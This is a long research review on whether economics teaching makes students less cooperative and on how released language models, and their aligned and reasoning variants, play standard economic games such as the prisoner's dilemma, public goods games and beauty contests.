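Proposers who had the lesson earned almost the same on average as those in the control group, $9.46 compared with $9.73. Responders accepted 66% of their offers, compared with 85% in the control group, and earned half as much as the control group's responders, $3.64 instead of $7.27. The proposers had learned what selfish responders would accept, but many of the responders they faced were not selfish.

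The lesson may have changed what students wanted, or students may have learned from it what the experimenters expected. Its title presented it as an explanation of how to play games like the ones they had just played, and it described how people *should* decide. The lesson on real behaviour had almost no effect, but this doesn't show which explanation is right. It reported average offers of about 45%, close to what the students were already offering, so even students who copied those offers to meet expectations would hardly have changed their own. Ifcher and Zarghamee point out that a lecturer's authority could affect students in the same way. They did not test whether the effect lasted beyond the hour. Girardi and colleagues suggest that it may have been temporary, which would explain why a whole semester of economics had no measurable effect.

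Some evidence suggests that a short lesson can affect behavior outside the laboratory. Frey and Meier cite an experiment by Blais and Young (1999) during a Canadian election campaign. Students heard a talk of 10 to 12 minutes on the economic model of voting, in which a person weighs the cost of going to the polls against the tiny chance of deciding the result. The talk lowered their turnout by 7 percentage points. Voting resembles a public goods game, so this is a fairly direct case of people behaving more like a theory after hearing it, though it is only one study of one decision.

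### What students do, say and expect

Frank and colleagues also asked students in two introductory microeconomics classes and an astronomy class how likely they and other people would be to act honestly in two hypothetical situations. In one, a business owner receives ten computers but is billed for only nine. In the other, somebody finds an envelope containing $100 and its owner's address. The students answered in September and again in December. One economics lecturer was a game theorist who emphasised the prisoner's dilemma, while the other specialised in the economy of Maoist China and spent less time on such material. The shift towards more cynical answers was most common in the game theorist's class and least common in the astronomy class.

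This apparent evidence that game theory in particular causes the harm has not held up well. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, note that the original paper reported no tests of statistical significance for the survey. When they asked two economics classes, a biology class and a psychology class the same questions, no change was significant at the usual 5% level. The two changes that were significant at the looser 10% level were both in economics classes and went in opposite directions. However, they compared class averages, whereas Frank and colleagues had tracked individuals.

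Yezer and colleagues then tested students' behavior by leaving unsealed, stamped envelopes in 64 classrooms at George Washington University, each holding ten $1 bills and a note about repaying a loan. Students posted 18 of the 32 envelopes left before economics classes and 10 of the 32 left before other classes. With so few envelopes, the difference is significant only at the 10% level, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of studying economics from differences in who chooses to study it. Still, the result is the opposite of what one would expect from the survey. Yezer and colleagues suggest that economics students may be more candid about being selfish. Frey and Meier similarly worry that economics students may treat laboratory games as a test of what they have learned, but not apply those lessons when they have real money to return.

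Etzioni (2015), in *The Moral Effects of Economic Teaching*, reviewed this literature and concluded that selection and indoctrination both play a part. For indoctrination, he relied heavily on the honesty survey. By his estimate, 27% of the economics students became less likely to say they would return the lost money, compared with 10% of the astronomers. He mentioned the lost-envelope experiment but left out the same paper's failed repeat of the survey. Some of his other evidence compares junior with senior students instead of following the same students over time. Etzioni was a long-standing critic of mainstream economics, and his review describes studies one by one without combining their results or weighting them by quality. His list of studies is useful, but his conclusion about indoctrination is stronger than the evidence he gives for it.

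Studying economics could also change how people act by changing what they expect of others. As the guilt example showed, a textbook could make someone defect just by making her trust her partner less. Gerlach tested this with 165 students at a British university. Each decided how much of £12 to offer another player, knowing that a third player could pay to overrule the split. Economics students offered £2.83 on average, about £2 less than students of arts or sciences. Both groups thought a fair offer was a little over £5, but economics students expected to receive £2.88, compared with about £4 for the others. Gerlach calculates that these lower expectations account for about 53% of the gap in offers. The calculation assumes that expectations shape offers, but students who have already decided to offer little may also expect little from others.

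Frank and colleagues tried to remove the effect of students' expectations about their partners by asking what they would do if they knew that their partner would cooperate. Of 31 students in an advanced economics class, 58% said they would defect, compared with 34% of other students. The answers were hypothetical, but they suggest that mistrust doesn't fully explain why economics students defect more.

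Espín, Correa and Ruiz-Villaverde (2021), in *Economics Students*, combine these findings by suggesting that selfish people choose economics, which then teaches them to expect selfishness. From the first year on, economics and business students in a survey of 600 students in Granada expressed less concern than other students about people poorer than themselves. Only the older ones were more likely than other students to agree that higher unemployment benefits make fewer people willing to work. But this is the standard answer in introductory textbooks, so the older students may just have remembered their course. Girardi and colleagues, who paid students for accurate guesses about real players, found no change in expectations over a semester.

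### From students to models

Language models don't choose what they are trained on, so the self-selection problem that researchers have debated for decades in studies of economics students doesn't arise. But a developer who includes more game theory may also include more mathematics and code, train a larger model, or use different post-training. Comparing two released models trained on different amounts of economics is therefore much like comparing business students with social workers, because the two may also differ in other ways that affect their behavior.

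Training two copies of one model on different text avoids most of this, but the experimenter still has to choose the second copy's text. If one copy is trained on game theory and the other on novels, the first might play differently because of the technical style or the arithmetic, or because its training text included fewer stories about friendship. Ifcher and Zarghamee's control lesson is a good template because it covered the same subject in the same style without assuming that anyone was selfish.

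Their experiment is also more like putting a passage of game theory into a model's prompt than like training, because students read the lesson and play a few minutes later, with the advice fresh in mind. That lesson had large effects while a semester of study had almost none, which suggests that prompting experiments are a poor guide to what training does.

The weak evidence for indoctrination in students also does not show that models are immune. Students start economics after some twenty years of dealing with family, friends and strangers, and they keep dealing with them during the course, so a semester of textbooks is only one influence on how they expect people to behave. A base model learns both game theory and how people treat each other only from its training data. However, that data includes far more ordinary human behaviour than economics, and economics textbooks are not all about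 selfishness. Yezer and colleagues say that many of their students arrive believing that every trade has a winner and a loser, and learn from economics that both sides can gain.

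## How released models play the standard games

The first language models that researchers tested on the standard games were often more cooperative than people. In 2023, Brookins and DeBacker had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 play the one-round prisoner's dilemma, and it cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. In *Nicer than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello had three models play 100 rounds against partners who defected at different rates. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 cooperated more than people do and were slow to retaliate, but Llama 3 exploited any partner who did not always cooperate. In another study, GPT-4 played grim trigger, which means it never cooperated again after its partner defected once. All of these models are now out of date.

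The 65% figure appears in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), a review of 15 studies described as comparing models with people, although two of them have no human comparison, according to Teo's own table. Teo finds models fairer than people in bargaining, more cooperative in social dilemmas and closer to Nash equilibrium in guessing games. Only their play in guessing games resembles that of homo economicus. The review relies heavily on abstracts, and 65% and 37% are the only pair of cooperation rates that Teo could verify.

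### Twenty-five models and 38 games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 826,990 decisions from 25 models made by seven developers. Each prompt explained the rules in words and listed what had happened in earlier rounds, and the model then chose between two letters, such as J and F. The prompt also gave the number of rounds, which was ten in most games.

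The models played alike in games of coordination and strategic reasoning but differed widely in how often they cooperated. Affonso measures the differences between models with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. It was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth. For cooperation, it is about 0.5 when calculated from the published rates, which ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

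| | Cooperation overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | In round ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
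| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Low variation shows that models agree, not that they play well. One of the coordination games is matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, so good players match only about half the time. One of the strategic-depth games looks faulty. As Affonso describes it, two players each ask for $11 to $20 and both receive what they asked for if the requests total $20 or less, but the smallest possible total is $22.

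The cooperation rates pool ten games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and three others, including one in which diners split a restaurant bill. Affonso compares them with the 37% of people who cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. This makes the cooperative models look more unusual than they are, because people also cooperate more when they keep the same partner. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) cites human data in which players cooperated 56.1% of the time over 100 rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners kept changing.

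The models also faced different opponents. Nine of them, including every Claude Opus and Sonnet, played only against scripted strategies such as tit for tat, and only once against each. The other 16, mostly small and cheap, also played against one another and against copies of themselves. Most of the models are conditional cooperators, so their cooperation rates depend on whom they play. Opus 4.6's opponents cooperated in 72% of rounds, while those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in only half. Haiku cooperated 68.5% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 5.1% after one defected. If it responded the same way to opponents who cooperated 72% of the time, it would cooperate in about 51% of rounds, compared with 37% against opponents who cooperate half the time. Different opponents could therefore account for over 40% of the gap between Haiku and Opus. This calculation is rough,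 since an opponent's cooperation depends partly on the model's own behavior.

Differences in opponents cannot explain the main result, though. When a partner had just cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%. In their explanations, GPT-5 Nano used "equilibrium" 2.7 times per thousand words and "fairness" 0.2 times, while Opus 4.6 used "equilibrium" 0.9 times and "fairness" 4.7 times. This is evidence only of generic performativity, since GPT-5 Nano might have defected without the theory too.

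### The last round

A cooperation rate may not distinguish a player who values cooperation from one who is waiting for the right moment to defect. Google's Gemini 3 Pro played much like a selfish player who faces tit for tat. It cooperated 54.1% of the time in round nine and never in round ten, the last round. GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell from 47.1% to 1.5% between those rounds, while Opus 4.6's barely changed, from 55.6% to 56.9%. People typically cooperate only 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of such games.

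Affonso suggests that the newest Claude models treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but accepts that they may not apply backward induction. The pattern doesn't hold for all of Anthropic's larger models, since Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 60.9% to 32.2%. Gemini's switch is only the first step of backward induction, which leads to defection from round one when carried through.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, give a clearer view because every model met the same partners. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 each played 20-round prisoner's dilemmas in which they chose between a green project and a blue one. Some partners followed a generous script, which rewarded cooperation and forgave many defections. Others followed an extortionate script, which cooperated just often enough to keep the model cooperating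 while earning more than it did. The researchers also told the models whether a partner had a cooperative or competitive reputation, and showed them a picture of the partner's face after each round.

The three models' overall cooperation rates were between 52% and 57%. Together they cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. But in the last round with a generous partner, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected, while Gemini always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. If the reputation was bad, Gemini cooperated more when the partner's face had looked cooperative.

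In Affonso's study, Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in a last round, so how Gemini plays the last round seems to depend on the set-up. De Melo and colleagues used a cover story, gave information about the partner and asked for an explanation of every choice. Any of these could have affected how Gemini played.

They also checked for learned habits with a harmony game, in which cooperation is the dominant strategy. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, from the previous generation, cooperated only about 60% of the time, and their explanations suggest that they were often trying to match the partner. The three newer models cooperated every time, in one run for each of the 18 combinations of partner script, reputation and expression. These newer models seem to choose based on the payoffs, at least when the best choice is this clear.

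### From one version to the next

Affonso reports that cooperation by OpenAI's models fell 33-fold across generations, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. That comparison mixes two lines of small models. Cooperation fell steeply in both, from 50.3% to 38.5% to 6.3% in the Mini models and from 15.1% to 1.5% in the Nano models. OpenAI's larger models did not show the same steep decline. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7% of the time, GPT-5.3 23% and GPT-5.4 48.4%.

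Google's models moved the other way. Cooperation rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. But Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated only 35.7% of the time, about 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro. Affonso has only around 60 games for each Pro model, but the gap is too large for chance alone to explain.

Neither company's models have moved steadily towards or away from homo economicus, so a result for one version is a poor guide to the next. Developers have already replaced most of the models in these studies.

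### When the prompt supplies the goal

In Affonso's games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 69% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 57%. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave these two models and GPT-5.2 one-round social dilemmas and told them to maximise their own points, and all three almost always defected. Only the much older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though it mostly free-rode in the public goods game.

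A model that defects under this instruction is following it. Tewolde and colleagues chose the instruction because game theory assumes that a player's payoff already includes everything the player cares about. It also suits their aim of finding rules that make selfish agents cooperate. But, as in the dictator games of Horton and colleagues, selfish play under instruction doesn't show how a model would play without the instruction.

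The two studies also differ in the number of rounds, which matters even when the instruction stays the same. Tewolde and colleagues repeated their dilemmas with an 80% chance of another round each time. On a scale where 0% is what players earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates, the models' average earnings rose from 7% to 59%. This is roughly what the theory allows, because their prisoner's dilemma pays 3, 2, 1 and 0, which puts the threshold for sustaining cooperation with grim trigger at (3−2)/(3−1), again 1/2. Changing the chance to 70% or 90% made little difference, which also fits the theory, since both are above the threshold. A 30% chance would have been a harder test because it is below the threshold.

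No experiment has yet compared how the same recent models play the same games with and without the instruction to maximise points. Affonso registered a plan to vary the stated goal but did not carry it out at scale.

Several newer models also defect in the one-round game. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Eight defected essentially every time, and GPT-4o was again the exception. Each model gave only ten answers, so the experiment could have missed occasional cooperation.

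Kundu and colleagues then told each model how similar its partner was to itself, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. In their written reasoning, they mainly cited their own payoff and rarely the total for both players. Cooperating can be in a model's own interest. Suppose a model thinks its partner will copy its choice with probability *s* and will otherwise defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is worth 3*s* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better if *s* is above 1/3. If the model instead thinks that a partner who doesn't copy it will do the opposite, defecting is worth *s* + 5(1 − *s*), so cooperating is better only if *s* is above 5/7.

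Standard game theory rejects this argument because one player's choice does not cause the other's. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, which is consistent with that view. Philosophers dispute the rejection, and the argument is harder to dismiss for two copies of one program than for two people. A model might cooperate because of this argument, so cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma doesn't prove that it cares about its partner.

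### Guessing what others will guess

In the beauty contest, where the target is two-thirds of the average guess, people's first guesses average about 37. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) reported an average of 36.56 in a laboratory session. In an earlier experiment of the same kind with different people, the average was 43.93.

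Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues put language models into contests that people had already played. Teo (2026) reports in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that the models guessed about 18. That is much closer to the Nash equilibrium of 0 than people's guesses are, but it is a poor guess against people. If the others average 37, the target is about 25, so 18 beats a guess of 37 but loses to any guess from 19 to 31. If they average 44, the target is about 29 and 18 is even further off. The models overestimate how far people will reason.

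A fair test should therefore score a model against real opponents instead of measuring its distance from 0. *BehaviorBench* (2026) does this with records of people playing the game on the teaching platform MobLab.

People expect models to know the theory. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), participants played beauty contests for a £3 prize and chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people. If people guess lower because they expect textbook play, their expectation helps make the theory true, since the average falls and the models' low guesses come closer to winning.

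Teo's own experiment uses the idea of level-k reasoning to test whether models reason through such games or recall a suitable answer. A level-0 player guesses about 50, a level-1 player assumes everybody else is at level 0 and guesses 33, and a level-2 player guesses 22. Teo ran six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a model family Alibaba released in 2024. Each size settled on one or two numbers, whereas people's guesses spread over several levels. Bigger models tended to guess lower, with two exceptions. The largest guessed 44.4 almost every time, which is the highest the target can be if nobody guesses above 67 and doesn't match any level of level-k reasoning.

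The same models played ten rounds of the four-player public goods game. People start by giving about half their tokens and then give about 0.9 tokens fewer each round, but the models' contributions rose slightly. The largest model gave more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, but it usually didn't cut its contribution in the last round, even when the prompt identified it as the last. Teo concludes that these models recognise the kind of game, recall a level of play that goes with it, and keep to that level.

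The public goods results are weaker evidence than they seem that models fail to reason backwards from the last round. Human contributions fall largely because conditional cooperators discover free-riders in their group and stop giving. Teo's groups contained copies of one model with identical settings, and if all four copies give steadily, a conditional cooperator has no reason to give less. The largest model did behave like a conditional cooperator. When Teo told it that the others had given one more token on average, it gave between 0.47 and 0.70 of a token more, close to the usual range for people. Giving in the last round could also reflect generosity instead of a failure to reason backwards. Affonso's results also show that some newer models treat the last round differently, which Teo attributes to their greater size.

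### How much depends on the set-up

In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) gave three small models from 2024 the same 121 one-round games that more than 500 people had played in an experiment at a games festival in Barcelona. The payoff was always 10 for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection. The payoffs for cooperating alone and defecting alone varied, so the games included prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and harmony games.

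Across the games, Llama's cooperation rates closely followed people's (correlation 0.89), while Qwen's followed the Nash equilibrium (0.93) and Mistral's matched neither well. Cera Palatsi and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have been trained on more game theory or may reason better about payoffs, but their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

When the researchers asked Llama for a one-letter answer, its choices looked almost random. Its choices resembled people's only after the researchers had asked for step-by-step reasoning and used a second model to discard answers with faulty logic. They had also rewritten the instructions several times. Words such as "opponent" and "cooperate" seemed to trigger memorised game theory. The models also often tried to beat the other player even when both would gain by cooperating, so the final instructions said that only a player's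 own points counted. These changes are sensible, but they leave it unclear which version shows how the model "really" plays.

The same Qwen model, which appeared to follow Nash equilibrium in the other study, behaved very differently in Gao and Raffo's small study, carried out at a high school. It cooperated in all 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed partner. It also cooperated every time when Gao and Raffo told it that its partner would keep changing.

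The prompts explain much of this. Gao and Raffo told the model to maximise its total points, but also told it that it was a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy, and they accepted only a single letter as an answer. In their printed prompt, cooperation is always "B" and always comes first, so a model biased towards the first option would appear perfectly cooperative. Affonso avoided this problem by shuffling the letters and their order.

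Even rounding a model's weights, which people often do to save memory, can change how it plays. With heavily rounded weights, one of Teo's smaller Qwen models guessed about 0.9 in the beauty contest, which looks like near-perfect equilibrium play. It guessed about 44.5 with lighter rounding and about 39 with still more precise weights.

Definitions of cooperation also vary. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports a 100% cooperation rate for Claude in its group game, although Claude contributed an average of only 10 of its 20 tokens. Grok's cooperation rate was 16% and Qwen's was 0%.

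The payoffs are another problem, because a model has no use for them. Cera Palatsi and colleagues told their models that each point was worth €10, but no model received any money. Multiplying every payoff by ten should not change what homo economicus does, because the best choice stays the same. Affonso cites earlier work in which models' cooperation changed with the stakes and with the language of the prompt. A model that responds to the stakes may be drawing on how people in its training text talk about large sums, which is hard to describe as caring about its own payoff.

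### What the spread says about training text

Affonso found cooperation rates ranging from 1.5% to 71.5% across models. If all developers train on much the same game theory, then reading it does not by itself determine how much a model cooperates. Even neighbouring versions from the same company, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, differ by 25 percentage points.

The conclusion depends heavily on that condition, which cannot be checked from outside because the companies do not publish their training mixtures. GPT-5 Nano might have trained on far more worked exercises than Opus 4.6, or it might have trained on the same ones and retained less of the surrounding material on ordinary human behaviour.

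A wide spread among released models can show that other influences on cooperation are strong, but it doesn't show that game theory has no effect, because comparing finished models cannot measure an effect they all share. Suppose that without any game theory in their training data, one model would cooperate 90% of the time and another 20%, and that including it lowers both rates by 15 points. The models then cooperate 75% and 5% of the time, and the gap between them is still 70 points.

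Teo's review proposes such a shared effect: for famous games, whose solutions appear all over the training text, a model retrieves the textbook answer, whereas people start from something like that answer and depart from it because their ability to calculate is limited. This explanation fits behavior in the beauty contest fairly well but fits cooperation badly. A model that retrieved the textbook answer would defect in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, but Opus 4.6 mostly cooperates. The 65% cooperation rate in the review's own table is just as hard to explain this way.

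The studies agree more about what models are able to do. Models from several companies defect when a researcher asks them to maximise their points in a single round, and cooperate much more under the same request when the game is likely to continue. They have evidently learned to play homo economicus when asked. They differ in how they play when the prompt doesn't specify a goal, and the later stages of training are an obvious possible cause. Affonso thinks that shared pretraining text gives models their common strategic skill, while each company's post-training determines how cooperative they are, but acknowledges that researchers cannot identify the cause from data on released models alone.

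## What alignment training and reasoning training change

Researchers can find out which stage of training makes a model more selfish by comparing related models that differ only in that stage. An aligned model is a base model that has been post-trained to give responses people prefer, so the two share the same pretraining text. If only the aligned model plays like the self-interested agent in game theory textbooks, pretraining on those textbooks was not enough to produce that behaviour. Other comparisons pair a reasoning model with a similar model that answers without reasoning first.

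### Predicting what people do

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 pairs of base and aligned models, from 23 model families, predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. Some people had bargained over a sum of money, haggled over a price or decided whether to believe a seller. Others had played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one.

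The researchers gave each model the rules and history of the game and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible answer. They then calculated how closely these probabilities correlated with what people had done. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison. The researchers excluded pairs in which neither model predicted people reasonably well.

| | Base model won | Aligned model won |
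|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes | 81 | 13 |
| **All games with several rounds** | **213** | **22** |
| One-round games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Prompt format doesn't explain the base models' lead. They still won about five times as often as the aligned models when both received plain text, and when both received the chat format that only the aligned models had trained on.

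The one-round results come from a separate collection of 2,416 games of 12 types, with about 93,000 human decisions. Aligned models predicted these decisions better than base models on every type. They also won on the first round of the bargaining games, by 61 to 32, but base models won from the second round on, by 82 to 4. So post-training made the models better at predicting people in some settings and worse in others. Shapira and colleagues think post-training shifts a model towards how people believe they should behave, and away from the bluffing and retaliation that develop as a game goes on.

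### Why prediction is not play

A model can predict people well without playing as they do. In the ultimatum game, a selfish responder accepts $1 out of $10, but many people reject such offers, so a model that expected everyone to accept would predict badly.

Correlation also ignores how often a model cooperates overall. Suppose people cooperate 30%, 50% and 70% of the time in three games. One model gives cooperation probabilities of 10%, 20% and 30%, and another gives 70%, 80% and 90%. Both sets of probabilities correlate perfectly with the human rates, although the first model would usually defect and the second would usually cooperate.

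In the one-round games, the aligned models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.41 with the Nash equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for the base models. The higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the aligned models were more selfish. Only one of the 12 types of game is a prisoner's dilemma, and in a harmony game the equilibrium is to cooperate. People's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium, so a model could also get closer to it by becoming more like people.

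A third of the games have several equilibria in which players make definite choices. For these games, Shapira and colleagues used the equilibrium in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities, which can be a poor guide to sensible behaviour. In a stag hunt where a shared stag is worth 4, for example, raising the value of a hare from 2 to 3 raises each player's probability of hunting stag in this equilibrium from one-half to three-quarters, although it should make people less willing to risk hunting stag.

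The researchers call the effect of post-training a "normative bias", but they use "normative" both for behaviour that people approve of and for equilibrium play. In the prisoner's dilemma, people may approve of cooperation, but the equilibrium is to defect. The win counts can't show which of the two post-training encourages.

### A base model that cooperates

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) studied play directly, though with models from 2024. It tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on the prisoner's dilemma, the base model and the one Meta trained to follow instructions, and measured which action each favoured at every layer of its network. The base model ended up almost certain to cooperate. The instruction-trained version also strongly favoured cooperation in its late layers, but its final layer reversed this.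 In actual games it cooperated only 2% of the time.

The model's defection depended on recognising the game. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos kept the payoffs and the action names but called the game a "two-player decision task", the model's average cooperation rate rose to 51%, with large differences between runs. Removing only the statement that mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium made almost no difference. We would expect both results if instruction training had taught the model the well-known answer to this game.

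Three larger models did the opposite and cooperated in every round of the named game, although the prompt told them to maximise their own payoff and stated the equilibrium. When the researchers also renamed the actions from "Cooperate" and "Defect" to "Circle" and "Square", these models cooperated 36% to 52% of the time. A model repeating the textbook answer should defect most when it recognises the game. These models seem to have responded to the ordinary meaning of "cooperate" instead.

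The base model's result is evidence against the idea that models are selfish after pretraining and learn to be nice from human feedback. However, it comes from one small model, whose cooperation may also have been a response to the word.

### Models that reason before they answer

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared five pairs of models in one-round games, with 100 trials of each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to the other player, who would receive double. In the public goods game, four players could each keep 100 points or put them into a pot that was doubled and divided equally. The table shows each result first without reasoning, then with it.

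| | Dictator game, average share given | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperated | Public goods game, contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then o1 | 50%, then 42% | 95%, then 16% | 96%, then 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, then Flash Thinking | 47%, then 30% | 96%, then 3% | 100%, then 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, then R1 | 49%, then 28% | 3%, then 0% | 23%, then 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off, then on | 41%, then 32% | 100%, then 96% | 99%, then 93% |
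| Qwen3-30B, thinking off, then on | 50%, then 10% | 100%, then 0% | 64%, then 0% |

In the last two games, as in Gao and Raffo's prompt, the cooperative option always came first, which could have inflated cooperation. The dictator game avoided this problem because it asked for a number. Reasoning reduced giving in that game in all five pairs, but the reductions were smaller except in Qwen's pair.

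Even the reasoning models were not consistently homo economicus. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, yet it gave away more than a quarter of its points in the dictator game. The lowest offer it would accept in the ultimatum game averaged about 22 points out of 100, compared with about 10 for V3. When R1 saw one stranger take points from another, it paid 6 points to punish the taker in all 100 trials. A player who cared only about its own payoff would give nothing away, accept any positive offer and never pay to punish.

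Li and Shirado then had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o gained a total of 3,932 out of about 4,000 possible points, while groups of o1 gained 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more at first by free-riding on GPT-4o, but GPT-4o responded by cooperating less.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a more complicated public goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, each copy chose between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and a group where they couldn't, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The prompts did not tell the models what to aim for. Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as people in an earlier experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4, and 69% of its contributions were 5 tokens or fewer, which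 the researchers counted as free-riding. The four models without reasoning training never free-rode.

The newer o3-mini fit the pattern less well. It free-rode 7% of the time at low reasoning effort, 0% at medium and 30% at high. Its average contribution was also largest at high effort, at 12.6 tokens, because it swung between giving a lot and giving little. If more reasoning steadily made a model more selfish, average contributions should have fallen. However, the high-effort result comes from a single run.

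### What newer comparisons find

Reasoning had a much weaker effect on cooperation in Affonso's repeated games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without its thinking mode and 39.3% with it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 28.5% and 26.5%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, cooperated more than V3, at 36.6% compared with 31%. In all three pairs, the thinking model scored higher in games of strategic depth, such as the beauty contest, but was not clearly less cooperative.

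The difference has at least two possible explanations. First, the models without a thinking mode could also write out their reasoning before choosing, which would narrow the gap. Second, careful calculation can favour cooperation in a repeated game, as it does against tit for tat. But in the game Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used, players' labels changed every round, so a model could not return a favour to a particular player.

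de Melo and colleagues also found that reasoning models responded more strongly to how a partner played than older models without reasoning did. One of the reasoning models was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still cooperated with generous partners in the last round, so a model can reason about a game at length and not conclude that it should defect.

Cooperation can also collapse without written reasoning. *The Memory Curse* (2026) studies how models' cooperation changes as they see more of a game's history, and includes tests in which the models gave no reasoning. It reports that in one dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one past round but only 25% when it saw 80, while Gemma 3 stayed at 100%. *Coopshift* (2026) reports that post-training amplifies this effect of memory.

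Some reasoning models also withhold help when they would lose nothing by giving it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) gave models a shared task that involved no market or money. OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times in its private reasoning, and both o3 and GPT-5-mini began to describe the task as trading. The models acted more like negotiators who assume that every favour must be returned than like homo economicus, which would have no reason to withhold such help unless it expected something in return.

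### Calculation, rewards or economics

A model that has never read any economics can still compare the payoffs and find that defecting gives it the higher one. Selfish play might therefore come from step-by-step calculation, or from training that rewards high scores, and have little to do with game theory textbooks.

Calculation alone cannot determine what to maximise, and the same arithmetic favours cooperation if the goal is the highest combined total. Li and Shirado did not give their models a goal, and told them it was uncertain which strategy was preferable, so the models that defected must have got the goal of maximising their own points from elsewhere. Game theory texts are one possible source because they usually assume that goal, but so do many board games and business articles, and reward training gives a model long practice at raising a score.

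Some evidence suggests that models can become less cooperative without reward training for reasoning. Li and Shirado asked GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, to write out its reasoning before playing the public goods game. With 15 steps of reasoning, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half. The three larger models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested went from always cooperating to cooperating roughly 0%, 15% and 22% of the time when asked to think step by step, though the prompt did tell them to maximise their own payoff. Neither experiment changed the models' weights, so the models could already give the selfish answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also has the same weights with its thinking mode on or off, so comparing the two modes tests the effect of reasoning rather than of reasoning training.

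Reward training can still change how a model plays, but rewarding a group's success doesn't guarantee cooperation in other games. *Avalon-M1* (2026) tracks how a model trained with rewards for a collective objective behaves in games outside its training. In a public goods game, the smaller version's contributions peaked at training step 100, collapsed at step 150 and partly recovered by step 200. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed at 94% to 97% throughout. In the stag hunt, the model chose the stag less and less after step 100, while its reasoning focused more on the safety of the guaranteed payoff, which suggests mistrust more than selfishness.

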